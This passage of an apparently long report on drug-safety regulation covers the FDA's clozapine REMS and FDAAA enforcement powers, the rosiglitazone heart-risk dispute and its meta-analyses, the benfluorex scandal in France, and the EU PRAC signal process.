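Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and it lowers the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do, according to The Medical Letter (2025). The REMS was meant to protect patients from severe neutropenia, the loss of white blood cells that the drug can cause. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and a pharmacist could not supply the drug unless the patient's blood count had been reported.

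The FDA (2025) re-examined the programme using published research, spontaneous reports and several studies of health records, which together covered 20 years. It asked whether the risk had changed since it approved clozapine in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how closely they monitored patients' blood.

The FDA ended the REMS for clozapine even though the drug had not become safer. The risk of neutropenia is still highest in the first 18 weeks and never disappears, and the FDA still tells doctors to test patients as often as before. But doctors now know much more about the danger than they did in 1989. Patients and carers told the agency's advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug, and the advisers found both its training and its paperwork unnecessary. The FDA decided that the boxed warning and a new leaflet for patients were enough.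 It stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme on 24 February 2025 and formally removed the REMS on 13 June.

The decision is reasonable, given what patients lose if they cannot get clozapine. The main uncertainty is whether doctors will keep ordering blood tests now that pharmacists no longer check for them. Most evidence on testing comes from years when patients needed a blood test to get the drug, so it is a limited guide to what doctors will do without that rule. The FDA could find out from insurance claims, which record the tests. The FDA says that Sentinel studies had contributed to the removal of two REMS programmes by December 2025.

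### Surveillance, trial results and the list of signals

Some parts of the Act give the FDA more information rather than more control over companies. One required the agency to build the surveillance system that became Sentinel, with coverage of 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

Another part of the Act expanded the public registry of clinical trials. Companies must register most drug trials and report the results, and the Act provided for tables of the serious adverse events in each group of patients. For approved drugs, the government can also demand the results of trials completed since September 1997 if it thinks publication is necessary to protect public health. Such rules would have helped the researchers who studied rofecoxib, who saw six of Merck's trials only because of lawsuits.

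A company that fails to report gets 30 days to correct the problem. The registry then displays a notice of the violation, and the company can be fined up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day of delay. Researchers with federal grants can lose the rest of their funding.

The Act also requires the FDA to screen its database of spontaneous reports and publish a quarterly list of potential signals. The screening originally had to happen every two weeks, but in 2016 Congress dropped that interval and told the agency to publish its criteria for listing a signal. A listing means only that the FDA is investigating, and the company does not have to do anything. The entry stays up until the agency decides no action is needed or takes action, such as changing the label or demanding more data.

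The FDA explains these possible outcomes but gives no overall figure for how often a listed signal leads to a label change. Even a high figure would be little evidence that publishing the list is valuable, because FDA staff have already judged the listed signals worth investigating and would investigate them even if the list were private.

### Fines and the ban on sale

Under the amounts Congress set in 2007, a company that defies an order on studies, labels or a REMS faces a fine of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If it continues after a written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million a month, up to a total of $10 million. A company would reach that total after about a year. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in $10 million in less than four days.

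The law also forbids the company to sell the drug while it is in violation. This is a much greater threat, but the FDA would hesitate to enforce the ban because patients would lose the medicine over a missed deadline. Concern about patients losing a medicine also made the FDA hesitate to withdraw drugs before 2007.

### Why companies still withdraw drugs by agreement

The Act barely changed the rules on withdrawal, except to make clear that the FDA does not have to order an assessment of a drug's REMS before withdrawing the drug. The committee had noted in 2006 that withdrawals were almost always voluntary, and the reasons it gave still largely apply. If the company objects, the FDA has to go through a hearing, and the drug usually stays on sale in the meantime.

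Companies also have reasons to agree. Doctors may stop prescribing a drug after a prominent warning, and every additional injured patient might sue. A company that cooperates may also be able to bring its drug back. The maker of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, took it off the market after an unexpected serious side effect, then worked with the FDA on a plan to supply it only through certified infusion centres. The drug returned in July 2006.

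The new powers probably make such agreements easier to reach, because the FDA can now threaten a company with a boxed warning or strict limits on distribution. They also make withdrawal less necessary, since the agency can restrict a risky drug while keeping it available to the patients who need it most. But a company that believes its drug is safe can still refuse to withdraw it. The FDA then has to choose between a long hearing, which it might lose, and restrictions that leave some patients exposed to the drug's risks.

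## Rosiglitazone (Avandia): shared evidence, different decisions

On 23 September 2010, American and European regulators announced different decisions about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. They had largely the same studies, and both thought the drug might cause heart attacks. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending it. The FDA kept it on sale under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), with restrictions that few patients would qualify under, then lifted most of them three years later. It is still uncertain whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks.

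### Approval on blood-sugar results

Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by making the body more sensitive to insulin. It and its main competitor, pioglitazone (Actos), belong to a class called thiazolidinediones. The FDA approved rosiglitazone in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar, and GSK did not have to show that patients had fewer complications or lived longer. But cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths in people with diabetes, so a drug that improves blood sugar and damages the heart could do more harm than good.

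The early trials gave some warning. In *Rosiglitazone*, Nissen (2013), the cardiologist who had advised the FDA on rofecoxib, notes that the drug raised LDL cholesterol by an average of 18.6%. Patients taking it also had more ischaemic events, such as heart attacks and angina, which result from poor blood supply to the heart (hazard ratio 1.8, interval 0.9 to 3.6).

The European agency's committee rejected the drug in October 1999, and Europe authorised it in July 2000. Silvio Garattini, a member, told the *BMJ* that the committee had received no new evidence in between (Cohen, 2010, *Rosiglitazone: what went wrong?*). Another member said that respected diabetes specialists had called to urge approval. Europe allowed the drug only as an addition to other tablets and barred it for patients with heart failure. It also required GSK to run a long trial of cardiovascular safety, called RECORD.

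Heart failure was the best-established danger, because rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart. The FDA added warnings about it in 2001. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) describes how the FDA and the European agency then moved in opposite directions on combining the drug with insulin. In 2001 the FDA refused to approve the combination without longer trials showing that it reduced illness and deaths. It approved the combination in 2003, although nobody had done those trials, and advised against it in 2007. The European agency had barred the combination from the start but lifted the ban at the end of 2007.

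### GSK's own pooled analysis

In 2004 the World Health Organization alerted GSK to reports of heart disease in people taking rosiglitazone. GSK pooled its trials and in September 2005 found 29% more ischaemic events on the drug, though the increase was not statistically significant. In May 2006 a larger analysis put the increase at 31%.

The FDA received that analysis in August 2006. It covered 42 trials with about 14,200 patients, and 1.99% of those on rosiglitazone had ischaemic events, compared with 1.51% of the others (hazard ratio 1.31, interval 1.01 to 1.70). In June 2007, the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, told a House committee why the agency had not informed the public. GSK had also sent a study of 33,363 patients' insurance records, which found no increase (hazard ratio 0.93, interval 0.80 to 1.10). The FDA objected that GSK's analysis had pooled patients from different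 trials instead of comparing them within each trial, so it decided to redo the analysis. It also worried that frightened patients would stop treatment and lose control of their blood sugar.

These reasons supported a careful announcement but did little to justify saying nothing. An observational study of patients who mostly had no history of heart disease was not enough to dismiss a warning from 42 randomised trials. European regulators changed the drug's label soon after receiving the analysis. The FDA was still working on its own analysis nine months later, when outside researchers published theirs.

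### The 2007 meta-analysis

GSK had put summaries of its trials online as part of a legal settlement with New York State, which had accused it of hiding a suicide risk in teenagers taking its antidepressant paroxetine. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials, 27 of them unpublished, using those summaries, FDA documents and published articles. These trials overlapped with those in GSK's analysis but were not all the same.

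There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients assigned to rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups. The pooled odds ratio, which for rare events is almost the same as the relative risk, was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98, P = 0.03). For cardiovascular deaths, it was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

The raw totals seem to contradict this, because 0.55% of the rosiglitazone patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.59% of the others. But the totals are misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. ADOPT, for example, followed patients for a median of four years and had twice as many in the comparison groups as on rosiglitazone. Many smaller trials lasted about six months and had more patients on the drug. As a result, more of the patients who were followed long enough to have heart attacks were in the comparison groups. A meta-analysis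 avoids this error by comparing patients only with others in the same trial, then combining the results.

The FDA issued a safety alert on the day the article appeared, and sales halved. That July its outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, but recommended keeping it on the market. In November the FDA added the possible risk to the boxed warning, which described the evidence as inconclusive.

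### Why pooling a few events is fragile

Many of the 42 trials had only one or two heart attacks or none, and with so few, the method of pooling can change the conclusion. Suppose researchers pool nine trials of a drug:

- One large trial has 1,000 patients in each group, with 20 heart attacks on the drug and 12 in the comparison group.
- Four small trials each have 200 patients on the drug and 100 in the comparison group, with two heart attacks on the drug and none in the comparison group.
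- Four more trials of the same size have no heart attacks at all.

A trial with two heart attacks among 200 patients on the drug and none among 100 in the comparison group has no usable odds ratio, because calculating it means dividing by zero. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to each group's counts of patients with and without heart attacks. The odds ratio becomes (2.5/198.5) ÷ (0.5/100.5), or 2.5. A different correction, which adds more to the larger group's counts (here 2/3 for the drug and 1/3 for the comparison), gives 4.0 from the same data.

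Adding 0.5 makes the drug look protective in the trials with no heart attacks. Half a heart attack among 200 patients on the drug is a lower rate than half a heart attack among 100 controls, so each of these trials gets an odds ratio of 0.5, as if the drug halved the risk. The correction that allows for group size gives 1.0, which means no difference.

The Peto method, which Nissen and Wolski used, needs no correction. For each trial, it calculates how many heart attacks would occur on the drug if they were spread in proportion to group size, and subtracts that from the number that did. If a trial has twice as many patients on the drug as in the control group, and two heart attacks, both on the drug, the expected number is 1.33 and the excess is 0.67. The logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is the total excess divided by its total variance, a measure of how much the excess would vary by chance.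 Across all the trials in this example, the excess is 6.67 and the variance is 9.65, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0. Trials without heart attacks add nothing to either total, so they don't affect the result.

| Method | Trials with no heart attacks | Pooled odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Peto | Left out | 2.00 (1.06 to 3.75) |
| Add 0.5 to each cell | Left out | 1.81 (0.94 to 3.48) |
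| Add 0.5 to each cell | Included | 1.59 (0.86 to 2.96) |
| Correct for group size | Included | 1.79 (0.94 to 3.38) |

The methods in the last three rows weight each trial by the precision of its result. Every estimate points towards harm, but only the Peto estimate is statistically significant.

The real trials showed much the same pattern. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone: can meta-analysis accurately estimate excess cardiovascular risk*, found 12 more eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, for a total of 54. When they pooled differences in risk instead of ratios, which let them include all 54 trials, the excess of heart attacks was no longer significant (P = 0.06). But when they pooled odds ratios only from comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups, the evidence of harm became stronger, with P values of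 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for cardiovascular deaths.

Diamond and Kaul, at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, also re-analysed the data and argued that the original method overstates risk when events are sparse, according to the hospital's *Re-Analysis of Controversial Meta-Analysis Says Writing Off Rosiglitazone May Be Premature*. With corrections, the risk was still raised, but not significantly. Friedrich and colleagues also got non-significant results from standard corrections, but they cite simulations in which those corrections understate effects. Methods less prone to this error gave results close to the Peto estimate. The 43% figure was therefore a reasonable summary of the trials, but its statistical significance (P = 0.03) depended on choices that other competent statisticians would have made differently.

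The trial data had weaknesses that no choice of formula could fix. Most of the trials had no independent committee to confirm heart attacks, because their purpose was to measure blood sugar. Drop-out rates were also higher in the comparison group in two-thirds of a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials submitted to the FDA in 2010, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. If researchers stopped recording events when patients left, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and would have counted more heart attacks among them even if the drug was harmless.

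### The RECORD trial

RECORD was meant to avoid these problems by following patients for years and counting cardiovascular events. It compared 2,220 people who added rosiglitazone to metformin or a sulfonylurea, both standard diabetes tablets, with 2,227 who took those two tablets together. GSK had to show that rosiglitazone raised the rate of cardiovascular hospital stays and deaths by no more than 20%.

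The trial succeeded. After an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone had died of cardiovascular causes or gone to hospital with cardiovascular problems, compared with 323 in the other group, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007) found that heart failure was clearly more common on rosiglitazone, with a hazard ratio of 2.15 (1.30 to 3.57). GSK had rushed out this interim report after Nissen and Wolski's article.

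RECORD had 64 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 56 in the control group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That range is compatible with no effect and also with the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. By a rough calculation, if the drug really raises the risk by 43%, a trial with only 120 heart attacks has about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. RECORD would have been too small to settle the question even if it had been run perfectly.

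The trial was also open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The committee that judged the events did not know, but it saw only the events that the trial's doctors and staff reported. If they were less likely to report a heart attack in a patient on rosiglitazone, the committee could not correct for that.

Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, looked for such cases in the records of 549 patients. He found 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one. In eight cases, all involving patients on rosiglitazone, staff had failed to send a possible event to the committee. Another 15 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have raised the relative risk to 1.4 and made it statistically significant. Most of the 549 records came from disputed cases, so they do not show how common such errors were in the whole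 trial. But random carelessness would not usually favour one side so heavily. GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no systemic problems that made the data unreliable.

The European agency had accepted RECORD's main result in 2009. It usually worked from companies' summaries and asked for more if it saw a need, whereas the FDA's rules gave Marciniak access to the individual case records. Marciniak read only about an eighth of these records, which ran to 1,438 pages for one patient.

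### The split at the FDA and the end of the TIDE trial

FDA staff had disagreed about rosiglitazone since 2007. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs after approval, wanted to withdraw rosiglitazone. Its staff accepted that the evidence was not definitive but thought the possible harm was too serious to wait. One of them, David Graham, who had also studied rofecoxib, found a 70% increase in serious ischaemic heart disease in the placebo-controlled trials, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory panel votes to keep rosiglitazone on market*. The Office of New Drugs, which handles approvals, thought a stronger label and a new trial would be enough. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, kept the drug on sale.

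The new trial, TIDE, compared rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, which was the comparison that doctors choosing within this class most needed. An earlier trial had found fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths on pioglitazone than on placebo, but nobody had published a large trial comparing the two drugs.

In July 2010 the FDA's advisers met again. Graham had just published a study comparing the two drugs in elderly Medicare patients, and Nissen had updated the meta-analysis, which now showed 28% more heart attacks on rosiglitazone. The advisers voted 21 to 3 that there was significant concern about rosiglitazone's risk compared with pioglitazone, and 18 to 6 that there was concern compared with diabetes drugs of other classes. They agreed much less about what to do:

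| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| No change to the label | 3 |
| Stronger warnings only | 7 |
| Stronger warnings and limited access | 10 |
| Withdrawal | 12 |

Supporters of almost any decision could claim a majority from the vote. Withdrawal got the most votes of any option, but 20 of the 32 voters wanted the drug to stay on the market, and 22 wanted either withdrawal or limited access.

The advisers also voted 19 to 11 to let TIDE continue, according to the Endocrine Society, but the FDA stopped the trial from treating new patients that month and ended it in September. Its leaders reasoned that investigators would have to tell volunteers that rosiglitazone might be worse for the heart than pioglitazone, and that they would probably never receive it outside the trial. This ethical objection is serious, but the FDA left on the market a drug it considered too suspect to test against pioglitazone,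 and ending TIDE removed the best chance of finding out which view of the drug was right.

### The decisions of September 2010

The European Medicines Agency (2010) concluded that the evidence as a whole supported an increased cardiovascular risk. Europe had already barred the drug for people with heart failure and limited its use in people with ischaemic heart disease. A study of how doctors prescribed the drug suggested that these limits did not work well, and the agency could not think of another measure that would reduce the risk. It therefore recommended suspending the drug until GSK could identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

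The FDA's leaders explained their decision in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg, 2010), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called the evidence of harm concerning but not definitive. New patients could receive rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they and their doctor had decided against pioglitazone for medical reasons. Existing users could continue if they appeared to benefit and acknowledged the risk. The FDA thought a new warning alone would be too weak, because doctors do not always read labels.

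The agencies differed mainly over whether anyone still needed rosiglitazone. The FDA believed that some patients had no good alternative, and it was investigating a possible link between pioglitazone and bladder cancer, which might rule out pioglitazone for a few more. The European agency did not think it could identify any group for whom rosiglitazone's benefits outweighed its risks. Both agencies thought most patients would lose little without rosiglitazone, so under the decision threshold described earlier, even uncertain evidence of harm justified keeping those patients off it.

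Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, attributed the different outcomes to the agencies' different legal powers. This explains part of the difference, since a REMS made doctors document that each patient qualified, while Europe had mostly relied on doctors to follow the label. But Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that the FDA's decision also implied that the drug was worth its risks for some patients, a medical judgement rather than a legal one.

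Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen accused the FDA of giving in to industry and said it should have banned the drug. Others could have accused both agencies of overreacting, because the evidence was hardly more certain than in 2007. The European agency had concluded as recently as March 2010 that it should renew the authorisation. Pouwels and van Grootheest suggest that the difference was that the agencies could no longer wait. In 2007 both could postpone a harder decision until RECORD ended, but by September 2010 it had ended without a clear answer and no other trial was coming.

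The FDA also disclosed more than the European agency. It published the 765 pages of evidence it gave its advisers and held their meeting in public, while the European agency refused to name the members of its advisory group. In Britain, a government advisory commission voted unanimously in July 2010 for withdrawal, but the letter sent to doctors later that month did not mention the vote and only advised them to consider alternatives.

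### The Duke re-examination and the end of the US restrictions

The FDA also ordered GSK to pay for an independent review of the RECORD trial's records. A research institute at Duke University led the review, which is described in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013). A program and human reviewers searched the trial's data for every sign of a death, heart attack or stroke. Doctors then judged 2,210 possible events without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

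| Outcome | Original hazard ratio | Duke hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The reviewers counted four more patients with heart attacks in each group than the original committee had, not 15 more on rosiglitazone. This is good evidence that the committee had not misjudged the recorded events in the drug's favour, but weaker evidence that RECORD was sound, because the reviewers could not assess heart attacks that were missing from the records. The review added only 328 person-years of follow-up to more than 25,000. Follow-up for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was complete for only 83% of patients,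 and the reviewers had enough information to properly classify 45.5% of the deaths.

According to NEJM (2013), Nissen doubted the Duke review and refused to take part when the FDA's advisers met to discuss it in June 2013, accusing the agency of choosing members who favoured the drug. Marciniak also attacked the review. Three senior FDA officials responded in a memo that nobody at the agency had assigned or requested his criticisms.

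The advisers recommended changing the restrictions, and on 25 November 2013 the FDA lifted most of them. It said that its concern was "considerably reduced" and that RECORD did not confirm the signal from the 2007 meta-analysis, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). RECORD did not refute the signal either, since a 43% increase in heart attacks still lay within its confidence interval. Two weeks later, Nissen called the case one of "regulatory hubris" in a *BMJ* article.

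In December 2015 the FDA (2015) removed what was left of the REMS. By then few doctors wanted to prescribe the drug, and the European suspension remained in place.

### The patient-level data

In 2013 GSK set up a website through which researchers could request the raw data from its trials. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained patient-level data from 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients. Their main analysis gave these odds ratios:

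| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heart attack, heart failure or death from any cause | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |

These figures are from the original article, which the *BMJ* corrected in 2021. The combined result is statistically significant mostly because of heart failure, a risk doctors knew about before the drug's approval in Europe.

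Earlier researchers had relied on incomplete summaries. Wallach and colleagues could compare the summaries with the raw data for 29 trials, and in 26 of those trials the raw data contained more heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had warned in 2007 that small changes in how events were classified could affect their result.

The choice of method still mattered. With the same raw data, the Peto method gave an odds ratio of 1.30 for heart attacks (interval 1.02 to 1.67), which was statistically significant, while the main analysis gave 1.17, which was not. The main analysis used a random-effects model, which allows the drug's true effect to differ between trials, whereas the Peto method assumes the effect is the same in all of them. But the researchers detected no such differences, so the gap probably comes from how the methods weight trials and handle groups with no heart attacks. When they added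 summary data from 103 more trials, the main estimate fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). Many of those trials were small and poorly documented, and some may have avoided recruiting patients with heart disease after the 2007 scare.

Rosiglitazone therefore clearly causes heart failure and may modestly increase the risk of heart attack. If the true increase is 17%, a trial would need roughly 1,270 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about ten times as many as RECORD had. Nobody is likely to run that trial for a drug that so few people take. The evidence comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone is more one-sided. Wallach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 observational studies in which rosiglitazone users had more heart attacks, heart failure and deaths than pioglitazone users, but without TIDE, no large randomised trial has confirmed this.

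### Heart-safety trials for new diabetes drugs

In December 2008, while the argument over rosiglitazone continued, the FDA issued guidance on how companies should show that new diabetes drugs do not harm the heart. It concerned major cardiovascular events, usually heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and relied on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk:

- If the upper end is 1.8 or more, the company has not shown enough to win approval.
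- If it is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA can approve the drug but may require a further trial afterwards.
- If it is below 1.3, the company generally does not need another trial.

If a drug has no effect on the heart, a company needs about 90 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a relative risk of 1.8, and about 460 to rule out 1.3. The looser limit lets a drug reach patients sooner, while the company has to keep collecting data to meet the stricter one. Guidance is not binding, but a company that used another method had to offer equally strong evidence.

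Rosiglitazone's early trials would have failed this test by a wide margin, because the upper bound for ischaemic events was 3.6. RECORD would have passed even the stricter limit, because the upper bound for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 1.17 in the Duke review. In that trial, fewer strokes on rosiglitazone offset the extra heart attacks. The combined measure also leaves out heart failure, the harm with the strongest evidence, so a drug like rosiglitazone could meet the standard and still damage some patients' hearts.

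The guidance led companies to run large trials they would probably not have run otherwise. Trials of saxagliptin and alogliptin found neither harm nor benefit on their main cardiovascular measures, and some commentators asked whether every new diabetes drug needed such an expensive study, according to Pink Sheet. In 2018 the FDA's advisers discussed whether the guidance was still worthwhile.

The most valuable result was unplanned. In 2015 a safety trial found that an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a newer type of diabetes drug, protected patients against heart failure, according to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*. Companies then ran trials of these drugs specifically for heart failure, one of which, DAPA-HF, reported positive results in 2019.

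## The EU's drug-safety committee and how it handles a signal

When Europe suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, the European Medicines Agency had only a working party to advise it on drug safety. In July 2012 the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which had a much stronger legal position, replaced the working party. By then France was dealing with the consequences of benfluorex, a drug that had stayed on sale there for years after sales ended in neighbouring countries.

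### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976. It was officially for overweight people with diabetes, but doctors also prescribed it widely to suppress appetite. It is chemically related to fenfluramine, another appetite suppressant. Fenfluramine left the market in 1997 because it could damage heart valves and cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Benfluorex left the Italian market in 2004 and the Spanish market in 2005 after reports of the same illnesses, according to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*. It stayed on sale in France, Portugal and Cyprus until 2009.

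A French doctor raised the alarm about benfluorex in 2007. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, a study at one French hospital, compared 27 patients whose leaking heart valve had no known cause with 54 patients whose leak had one. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, against three of the 54. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and earlier use of a fenfluramine drug, the odds ratio for benfluorex use was 17.1 (confidence interval 3.5 to 83). The study was small, but even the lower limit of that interval is a large effect.

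A randomised trial comparing benfluorex with the diabetes drug pioglitazone also found harm. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports new valve leaks in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, an odds ratio of 2.97 (1.91 to 4.63). Most of the leaks were slight and none caused symptoms, so the trial is good evidence that benfluorex damages valves but does not show how many people it killed.

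Estimates of deaths from Mediator in France range from at least 500, in Patsnap Synapse's *Servier on the hook for €471 million over Mediator diet pill scandal* (2023), to as many as 1,800, in The Malaysian Insight's *French pharma firm ordered to pay millions over deadly diabetes drug* (2023). Fournier and Zureik estimated about 1,300 deaths and 3,100 hospital stays. They multiplied the number of hospital stays by the share they attributed to the drug, then scaled up to national consumption. Three Servier employees, Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu, disputed the method in *Letter to the Editor* (2012). They had an obvious interest, but they made the useful point that the calculation reused the data behind two earlier estimates, so the three estimates don't independently confirm one another.

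A Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter in 2021. In December 2023 the appeal court went further, according to its press release (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023). It found that Servier had knowingly hidden the drug's appetite-suppressing effect since before the launch, had obtained its approval and renewals by fraud, and had defrauded the health insurers that paid for it. The court fined six Servier companies a total of about €9.2 million and ordered them to pay the insurers €415.6 million. It also sentenced a former head of the group, Jean-Philippe Seta, to four years, three suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. Servier said it would appeal to France's highest court, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported.

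The judges also concluded that Servier should have warned the regulator, doctors and patients about the lung disease from 1995 and the valve disease from 1997, and recommended limits on the drug's use, because it knew enough by then to do so. French patients kept taking the drug for 12 years after 1997. Claims are still being processed. By Servier's own count (2026), patients had filed 10,241 claims with the public compensation office and 1,183 in the civil courts by June 2026. The courts or their experts had examined 993 of the civil claims and attributed 263 to the drug.

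### What the case changed in EU law

The European Commission proposed the EU's main drug-safety reform in December 2008, a year before benfluorex was withdrawn, so the drug did not prompt it. The reform became law in December 2010, just after the benfluorex scandal broke in France. It created PRAC and widened the legal definition of an adverse reaction to include harm from overdoses, misuse and medication errors.

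The case had more influence on amendments in October 2012. The Commission had checked how the new rules would have dealt with benfluorex and found gaps. Since then, a company that stops selling a medicine has had to tell the authorities why, including whether safety was a reason. If it was, or if a country is considering a suspension on safety grounds, the EU must review the drug for all its members.

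Under those rules, the Italian withdrawal of 2004 could have led to a review that covered France. But this works only if the company declares its reasons honestly, and the appeal court found that Servier had concealed what it knew for decades.

### Who sits on PRAC and who decides

Each EU country appoints one member of PRAC and an alternate. The Commission adds six independent experts, in fields such as clinical pharmacology and epidemiology, along with one representative of health professionals and one of patients. The committee meets about once a month.

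PRAC only makes recommendations. Where they go next depends on how the drug was approved:

- **Medicines with a single EU-wide approval:** the recommendation goes to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which also advises on approving new drugs. If the approval itself has to change, the Commission makes the legal decision.
- **Medicines approved country by country:** the recommendation from a referral goes to a coordination group of the national authorities, known as the CMDh. If its members all agree, each country carries out the decision. If they only reach a majority, the Commission issues a binding one.

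Either body can depart from PRAC's advice but has to explain why. This arrangement gives safety specialists a formal say, which the FDA's safety office lacked when it argued for withdrawing rosiglitazone. For many drugs, though, the committee that next considers PRAC's advice is the one that recommended approving the drug.

### From a report to a recommendation

A signal goes through six steps:

1. **Detection.** EMA staff screen the EudraVigilance database for medicines with an EU-wide approval, and national authorities divide up the rest, usually with one lead country per substance. Where there is no lead, all the countries that approved the medicine share the job, according to EMA's *Signal management*.
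2. **Validation.** An assessor reads the reports behind a statistical excess and decides whether they contain enough evidence of a new link to justify more work.
3. **Confirmation.** Within 30 days, a designated PRAC member or the lead country decides whether the committee should look at the signal.
4. **Prioritisation.** PRAC decides how quickly to act and under which procedure, depending on how serious the harm is and how many patients it might affect.
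5. **Assessment.** The committee usually asks the company to review all its data on the suspected harm. Pacurariu, in a thesis on the system, found that 65% of these reviews were due within 60 days and 12% within 30, while 20% could wait for the company's next periodic safety report.
6. **Recommendation.** PRAC can close the matter, keep watching, ask for a study, change the product information, have a letter sent to doctors or start a full review of the drug.

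Most potential signals never get past validation. National authorities and the EMA reviewed more than 26,000 in the first six years. They validated 563, or about 1 in 46, and confirmed 465, according to RAPS. PRAC assessed 453, and more than half of its recommendations changed the product information, as EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system* reports. Nobody followed up the 25,000 or so rejected signals, so these figures don't show how many of them were real harms.

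### Ordinary and urgent referrals

A full review of a drug's benefits and risks is called a referral. A country, the Commission or the company can ask for an ordinary referral. PRAC has 60 days to complete it but can extend the deadline by up to 90 more, and the time companies take to answer questions doesn't count. In the meantime, it can recommend temporary measures, as it did in 2020 when it recommended suspending the skin gel Picato.

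The urgent procedure applies when a country or the Commission is considering suspending or revoking an approval, or when a company has pulled a drug for safety reasons. PRAC then has 60 days, with no extension, and the CHMP or the CMDh has 30 more. A country that thinks its patients can't wait that long can suspend the drug on its own territory at once, but must tell the other countries by the next working day.

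PRAC handles safety reviews and signals at the same time. In September 2026 it began a safety review of injectable iron medicines, the EMA announced. The next month it began a review of Deanxit, a medicine for depression and anxiety, and took up a signal about immunoglobulins (antibodies from donated blood), according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026).

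### The first 18 months

*A description of signals during the first 18 months* (Pacurariu, Straus and colleagues, 2014) counted 125 signals about 96 medicines up to the end of 2013. Spontaneous reports prompted 62% of them. Drugs with a signal had been on the market for a median of 12 years, compared with 20 for drugs without one, so newer drugs produced more signals, but older ones still produced some. A few signals began with a single case report.

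By January 2014, PRAC had finished evaluating 95 of the signals. Pacurariu lists the outcomes, and one signal could have several:

| Recommendation | Signals |
|---|---|
| Change the product information | 51 |
| Routine monitoring only | 33 |
| Start a referral | 9 |
| Send a letter to health professionals | 7 |
| Change the risk management plan | 7 |

The median time from PRAC's first discussion of a signal to its decision was 30 days, and PRAC decided 43% of cases at the first meeting. These figures make the committee look faster than it is, because they leave out the time before that discussion, 17 signals that were still unresolved and 13 that PRAC had moved to other procedures. The EMA's six-year review gives a median of five months from confirmation of a signal to a recommendation to reduce a risk, which is a better guide to how long a new warning takes.

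### Eighteen products that lost their approval

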